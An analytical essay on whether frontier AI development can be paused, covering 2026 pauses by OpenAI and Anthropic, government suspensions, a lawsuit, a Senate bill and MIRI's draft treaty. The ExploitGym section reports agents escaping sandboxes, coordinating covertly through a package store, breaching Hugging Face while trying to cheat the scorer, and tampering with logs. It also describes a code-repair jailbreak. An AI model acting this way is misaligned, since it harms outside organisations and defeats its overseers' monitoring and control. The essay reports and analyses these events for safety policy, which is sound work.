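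| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | CFCs in 1987 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of laboratories, many with the same funder | A limited number of chemical companies | A few developers of frontier models; many people who modify open-weight ones |
| Substitutes | Other experiments, or waiting | Other gases for most uses | Older models for many tasks |
| Detectability | Poor | Good, through air samples | Better for large training runs than for private use |
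| Cost of copying | Low, since bacteria multiply | Every tonne needs raw materials and a factory | High for training, almost nothing for existing weights |
| Military value | Potentially high | Low | High |

Like CFC production, frontier AI training is concentrated in a few companies, and it also depends on a few makers of advanced chips. But AI has no funder like the NIH that can make safety a condition of most grants, and investors in AI companies generally want them to keep going. The biologists gave up seven months of research with no product in sight, while OpenAI and Anthropic would give up growth in businesses that already earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

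Only some uses of AI have substitutes, as CFCs did. A family with a refrigerator wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. Similarly, a business that uses AI to sort invoices could manage with last year's model, so a halt to new frontier models would affect it little. But a company or an army that wants a more capable model than its rival's has no substitute, because it wants the lead itself. The Montreal Protocol did not involve that kind of demand.

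A treaty against training new models would leave existing weights in use, as the Montreal Protocol left old refrigerators in use, but weights are far easier to reproduce than CFCs. A secret CFC plant needs a steady supply of raw materials, and every tonne that escapes makes the production easier to detect in the atmosphere. Someone who copies model weights needs neither a factory nor a supplier, and the copy does not break down after 50 years as CFCs do. However, a stored copy does no harm until somebody runs it, whereas CFCs already in the air cause damage without any further human action.

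Supporters of an AI halt should worry most about military value. The Chinese foam makers were saving a little money and stopped when their government enforced the law. The Soviet government ran its weapons programme itself, despite having signed the ban, and could keep inspectors out. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model for its armed forces could do the same, so a treaty would need some way to detect the work from outside.

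## How AI developers paused models in 2026

OpenAI paused training in August 2026 only after its own AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, whereas the biologists of 1974 put off their experiments before anyone had come to harm. In June the White House had suspended two of Anthropic's models. In September OpenAI paused training again and shelved a new model, and on 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

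### The test that reached Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a security flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion was mainly the work of a research model that the company never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

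The table lists the practices that should have contained the agents, based on the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

| Practice | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Keep each agent away from the internet and from other agents | Agents got out through software flaws that nobody had known about |
| An internal store of software packages | Let agents install software without going online | Agents left messages for one another in it and reached the internet through it |
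| Security alerts and on-call staff | Catch intrusions early | Staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Alert staff when a model plans something dangerous | OpenAI used it on much of its other work but not on these tests |
| Filters, standing instructions and automatic review | Prevent dangerous actions in products | OpenAI had left them off to measure the models' full ability |

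The package store was the weak point because it had an internet connection and many agents shared one login to it. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. By late June, agents had gained administrator privileges on the store. OpenAI then rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found new ways to leave messages and get online.

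The agents intruded on Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Most of these agents already had the hidden text by then, but carried on because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

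Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), puts the number of agents on the unsanctioned channel at about 1,200 in a summary with the same title. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

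OpenAI claims that the practices it left out would have helped greatly. In a test it built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It improved that monitoring with the incident in mind, so the estimate may be too optimistic. Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks may not be enough. If one agent in ten would attack infrastructure without the safeguards and one in 1,000 with them, a test with 1,200 agents would still produce about one attacker, and that agent could post its method where the others would find it.

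### Who noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package store, but the managers in charge did not realize that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

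Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI discovered that agents were attacking its internal research systems. The following day its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. The attack on OpenAI's systems played no part in the breach of Hugging Face, but without it OpenAI might have taken longer to discover that its models were responsible.

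Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so they could add little about the missed warnings. The account of May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though it does not flatter the company.

Other developers had similar failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's hacked three companies and Meta's hacked one, mostly during security tests. Google disclosed its cases in September, four months after they happened, following questions from the Wall Street Journal.

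### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage and deleted the other copies. This was close to a complete recall, because OpenAI held every copy. Even so, staff found another version of the model still running on 29 July.

The later halts covered more of OpenAI's work.

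| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted | What the restart required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research, where it met the new controls | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Hold on the largest run | The largest reinforcement-learning run then planned | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | Evidence from the smaller runs that the model behaved and the safeguards worked |
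| September pause | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Unclear | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its public release, planned for October | Releases of other models | OpenAI released a later version, Astra 6.2, by 26 November | OpenAI spoke of balancing capability against unauthorised behaviour, but gave no test |

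Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Pausing this stage was sensible because OpenAI found that probing of its systems and unauthorised messages between agents had increased during one reinforcement learning run, and that training had rewarded some of the probing. The two-week figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest run was still on hold, and it started that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

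OpenAI's rules for restarting now require monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

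These measures did not keep every agent offline. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run began, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also attributes the pause to a model that gained unauthorised internet access, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

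It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November, according to thezvi's blog post *AI #196*. OpenAI could hardly have tested and launched them without letting them use tools, so it has probably lifted at least that part of the pause for some models. But it might have done most of their training before September, so the releases are weak evidence about whether it has resumed training more capable models.

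In a separate decision, OpenAI shelved a single release, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Keeping the model from the public removed the risk from customers' use, but it would not by itself have prevented another breach like the one at Hugging Face, because the model behind that breach had never been on sale.

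### The White House's suspension of Claude Fable 5

On a Friday in mid-June, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just introduced. Officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block, that Amazon had told them about. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, written a week into the suspension, officials telephoned Amodei and later complained that he explained why he saw no need to shut the model down instead of doing so.

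The jailbreak apparently amounted to asking Fable to fix some code. Fable would refuse to hack a server, but it would find and repair the weaknesses in a program, and a reader could work out from the repairs how to attack the original. The administration required Anthropic to fix this before Fable could return. In thezvi's view that was impossible, because a model that can write secure code has to be able to recognise insecure code. Anthropic could have blocked such requests only by making Fable much less useful to programmers.

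The suspension lasted about 18 days. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed anything to satisfy the administration, or whether officials dropped or softened their condition, so the suspension is a poor model for later ones. Italy's Garante gave OpenAI nine written conditions and a deadline, and California's DMV told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement, so outsiders could see what each company still had to do.

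The pause probably gave little protection, too. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses that Fable found in the demonstration, so an attacker could have used either one in the meantime. The episode shows that the US government can take a leading hosted model out of service with a few hours' notice at most. Supporters of a halt may find this encouraging, but a government that can act so quickly for a disputed reason can also make serious mistakes.

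### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Anthropic acted without such an order, and Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. He announced the measures in an essay that also proposed five principles for legislation. Three of the measures restrict different things, but most headlines mentioned only the delay in training.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
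|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model, moved from November to January | Smaller-scale research and the sale of existing models | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models, or of some of them | Existing products | When Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained model in research to make future models more capable | Its use in safety, alignment and security work, once cleared for internal use | 14 days after training, for each model that advances the frontier |

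Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic is using the extra weeks to make its weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and is now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The security work may matter more than the delay, since nobody can recall stolen weights.

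Accounts of the release hold differ. Scripps News describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a delay to some of them. If only some were delayed, Anthropic could keep releasing other frontier models during the hold. It had released two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the announcement.

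The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* explains why the subject has become urgent. METR's researchers estimated in November that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had about doubled in a year, largely because of help from AI.

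Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one advanced model while it ran more tests and strengthened its monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. This delay received the least attention of the measures, but it comes closest to addressing what went wrong at OpenAI, where an unreleased model ran in a test without adequate monitoring.

### How much time the measures buy

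The day after the announcement, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published estimates of how much each measure would delay AI development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is as good at AI research as the best humans and could fully automate the work of improving AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate nearly all white-collar work.

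| Measure | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The only estimate of how long the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities in general is a median of two to three days. Lifland suspects that the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

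The six-week pause causes a delay of a few days, mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods and existing models during it. They will start in January with better methods than they had in November. The waiting period has a larger effect because it repeatedly keeps researchers from using the newest model.

Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the previous one did, and a company waits w days before using it. During the wait, researchers do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so the wait delays research by w × (1 − 1/s) days. If the new model speeds research up by 10%, a 14-day wait causes a delay of about 1.3 days. If it doubles the pace, the delay is 7 days, and it can never exceed 14. Waits therefore slow research most when each new model makes research much faster than the last one did, which is also when people would most want to slow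 down.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the waits would gain far too little time. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, so the waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Even that figure is generous, because he assumes that no progress happens during a wait. By the earlier calculation, if each generation made research 1.5 times as fast, six waits would gain 28 days.

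The AI Futures Project's own estimates come from a far more detailed simulation, but Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions. They also depend on favourable assumptions. The figures for the longer wait are based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The figures for the 14-day wait are based on Anthropic keeping it up for the whole period in which AI is speeding up its own development, though the company has promised only an experiment. If one company waits while an equally advanced rival does not, the rival reaches the milestones no later than it otherwise would.

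Besides adding delay, a two-week wait gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Lifland thinks it is also useful practice for a company that may need longer waits later. OpenAI's experience suggests that two weeks could be enough to catch some problems if someone is watching. Its agents began leaving messages on 12 May and were online by 26 May, 14 days later.

### Possible, small or commercial

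People who think AI can be halted could reasonably cite these cases. Many critics of the 2023 open letter thought it fanciful that a laboratory would stop its own training. Since then, OpenAI has paused training twice, at what it calls significant cost, and Anthropic has delayed a training run just as it was going public. Neither company lost the ability to resume. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. Only the first is about feasibility, and it concerns a halt by one side, which the 2026 pauses were too short to test.

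The halts were also too narrow to hold back the industry, and customers buying AI services that autumn would hardly have noticed them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last, Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, a Google employee had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI also released its two new models in November, as did Anthropic.

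Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by launching its next model six weeks late, even if the world gets dangerous AI at almost the same time. Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 was probably for Mythos, which Amodei says the company held back from February to June. An unauthorised group still got access to the model in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

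*Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a sceptical software developer in Tech Trenches, makes the commercial case. Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing of 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and listed the delay as a risk to investors. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. After the listing, the same delay was presented as evidence of responsible leadership. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but this is only weak evidence that the delay didn't alarm investors, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

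The October filing counts against the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. Companies do not usually make up bad news for prospective investors, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic may well have timed the essay for commercial reasons, and it benefits from appearing careful, but a company can delay a training run for good reasons and then advertise it.

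The criticism that the companies judge themselves is harder to answer. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when pretraining was due to start, whether an experiment counts as capability research, or what would satisfy the company in January. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find that out. OpenAI likewise decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to restart in August, and less than a month later another agent got online.

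Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators could check the dates of a training run and read the logs to see which jobs used a new model. thezvi writes that the companies have so far let evaluators in but withheld some of what employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's pace of development, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

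## Proposals to freeze frontier AI development

Anthropic and OpenAI paused voluntarily in 2026, and each company will decide when to resume. Some people want a freeze that the companies could not lift. The Future of Life Institute called for a ban in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which drew tens of thousands of signatures but did not specify who would enforce the ban. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty that specifies this, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four main contributors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

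In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked a California court to stop five companies from developing new models.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it | What would stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Today's systems |
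| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence for good, and advanced AI development for a time | A new federal agency | For the pause only, the agency's rules and review process | Probably today's systems, though the definition is loose |
| Non-profits' lawsuit | New models from five companies | A San Francisco court | Unclear | Today's chatbots and subscriptions |
| Draft treaty | Very large training runs, and research that makes training more efficient | The United States and China, with other members | Their joint decision, perhaps after decades | Existing models, on monitored chips |

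### The Sanders–Casar bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Development of advanced AI would stop until the agency was running and had clear rules. A person who tried to evade the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

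The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something far more capable. A lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already meet the summary's definition, and the agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. The bill is therefore the most likely of the four proposals to remove existing tools, perhaps by accident. Its other definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is narrower but very hard to test for.

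It is unclear whether Senator Sanders has introduced the bill. His office called it "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, but MeriTalk reported that he introduced it that day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet public and that the bill's level of support was uncertain. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump has so far preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves.

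Sanders had tried a less direct method in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Companies could keep training models in existing data centres, so the bill would mainly limit how fast their computing power grew.

### The lawsuit of 12 November

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The four groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's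 AI division* describes this as a public nuisance claim. The groups' evidence includes the break-ins by AI agents and warnings by the companies' own executives that AI could destroy civilisation.

The groups also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with AI's harms. That claim matters because California lets private plaintiffs sue over an unfair business practice only if they have lost money or property because of it.

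A coalition of nonprofits wants a judge to bar five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that people could keep using today's chatbots. But an order against all new models would also stop a company from replacing a flawed model with a safer one. The coalition's press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, describes a narrower freeze on the most advanced systems. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund says in the release that the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans have a say in its future. To decide when to lift the freeze, a court would need a condition it could check.

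In October, eight states sued OpenAI, asking for financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models that the company cannot keep aligned with human values. No judge had ruled on the request by mid-November, and an earlier case suggests that a ruling may take a while. Florida had sued OpenAI separately in June and asked in September for an order against developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reports that Florida's request was still pending two months later.

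The break-ins are the groups' best evidence because they have already happened. A judge might well order tighter controls on testing, or the outside oversight that Florida wants, but stopping five companies' research over a disaster that has not occurred would be a much bigger step. Such an order would also bind only those five, so Chinese developers of open-weight models, who trail them by months, could continue their work.

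### How the draft treaty would limit training

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Their draft puts the United States and China on an Executive Council, each with a veto, and gives the daily work to a technical body under it.

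The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations | Training a new model from scratch | Training an existing model further |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | With approval and monitoring | With approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | With approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
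| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Anyone planning a run that needs approval would have to show the technical body the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to agree in writing before the run began, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

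The treaty's upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times what the treaty would allow. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the treaty's limit, and developers may still train models that exceed that threshold.

### Tracking the chips

A limit on operations is only useful if inspectors can find the chips that perform them. The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, an AI chip designed by Nvidia, or their equivalent to keep them in a declared facility, though they could still own the chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced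 processors.

Scher and colleagues calculate that a small, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at a realistic speed, could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

Inspectors at a declared facility would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions, so slow cables between them would hamper training but leave most ordinary use unaffected. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure the power supply and rerun a job to check that its owner had described it truthfully. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

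Intelligence services can probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft therefore also relies on sales records, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours.

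Each challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness. The two countries would also spy on each other, as they do now, but if one vetoed an inspection, the other would have to either ignore its evidence or escalate.

### Limiting research and punishing violations

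The draft prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban also covers research on faster AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small team with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape notice. The rule might also be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the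 case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech.

A member that seemed to be cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, including those of a country that never joined the treaty. Members would promise not to retaliate, but other countries would not be bound by that promise, so an attack on the data centres of a nuclear-armed non-member could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to help prevent.

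Leaving would be difficult too. A country would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its large clusters or disable them under supervision.

The treaty has no end date. The council might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and there were strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. They admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful capabilities, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

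### If training keeps getting cheaper

The main technical objection to any limit of this kind is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If the number needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ 3ᵗ after t years. A run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²³ two years from now. Sixteen H100s could then finish it in 81 days, while today's run would take them two years.

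The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies both ends of that interval to the treaty's limits.

| Speed of progress | Fall per year | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10²⁴ | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
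| Halves every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²³ | 7.8 |
| Falls threefold a year | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²² | 2.8 |

At any of these speeds, someone could train today's prohibited models within a decade without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed about sevenfold.

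The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, and its director could do so immediately for up to 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. But the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. If it were divided by three each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about two after two years and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

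Their main answer is therefore to restrict research so that the requirement falls more slowly. The restriction would not have to work perfectly. If secret research and accidental discoveries still cut the requirement by a factor of 1.2 a year, it would take 25 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²². The upper limit is also set below the largest training runs of 2025 to leave some room for progress, and tests of the medium-sized models that the treaty allows would show how fast the requirement was falling. The treaty could probably withstand such gradual progress, but not a breakthrough that cut the requirement a hundredfold overnight.

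The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says that progress has sped up drastically since that summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. If Amodei is right, a company could obey the training limits while its existing models did the prohibited research. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run.

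### Amodei's principles and the White House Accord

Amodei wants to regulate frontier development without stopping it. Common Dreams (2026) summarises the five principles for legislation in his essay of 30 November:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model.
2. Independent testers must examine the model, and the government may block it.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
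4. Companies must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The government's power to block would cover training and internal use as well as public release. Lifland quotes Amodei's condition that officials follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This condition would rule out actions like the White House's suspension of two Anthropic models by telephone in June. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

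His plan lets a company proceed unless tests or thresholds stop it, whereas under the freeze proposals nobody may proceed until someone has shown that doing so is safe. This difference matters most when the tests are unreliable, as they increasingly are for the most capable models.

So far, the United States has a weaker arrangement than either at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that broke it would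 risk public embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

### Amodei's case against stopping

Amodei has three reasons for calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

One objection to a freeze is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, since Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause. It is a much weaker reason to reject a treaty that China had signed and inspectors could verify. Amodei seems to accept some of this. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

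Amodei also points to AI's benefits, predicting in his September essay that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If the prediction is even partly right, a halt lasting decades would result in many preventable deaths. The draft treaty would keep existing models and specialised medical AI, which would reduce that number, though nobody can estimate well by how much. But Amodei's prediction is about much more capable general systems, which the treaty would rule out.

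His last reason is that he believes companies can build AI safely. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small". Yet ABC News notes that in 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Both can be true if he expects people to make many wrong choices, but then his confidence that safe development is possible is little evidence that it is likely.

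Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have learned little from such simple models. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The remaining dispute is about how much time developers need and whether they must stop development to get it.

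### Replies from people who want more

The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years to learn how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence. Lifland argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how, and that the American lead over China is far too short to provide the time. He therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown, for which MIRI's draft is one possible model. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing. This plan addresses Amodei's worry about rivals better than a simple call to stop, although the initial pause would use up some of the lead that American companies would need if they had to resume.

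The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, Amodei's objection is to a one-sided pause. If not, his case must rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be developed safely, which Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain. Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts that they would constrain companies, because a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little.

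Common Dreams reports that Casar replied on the evening the essay appeared, saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". He didn't address whether a ban is feasible, though his point about enforcement is fair. California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risks, but no federal law yet contains any of Amodei's principles.

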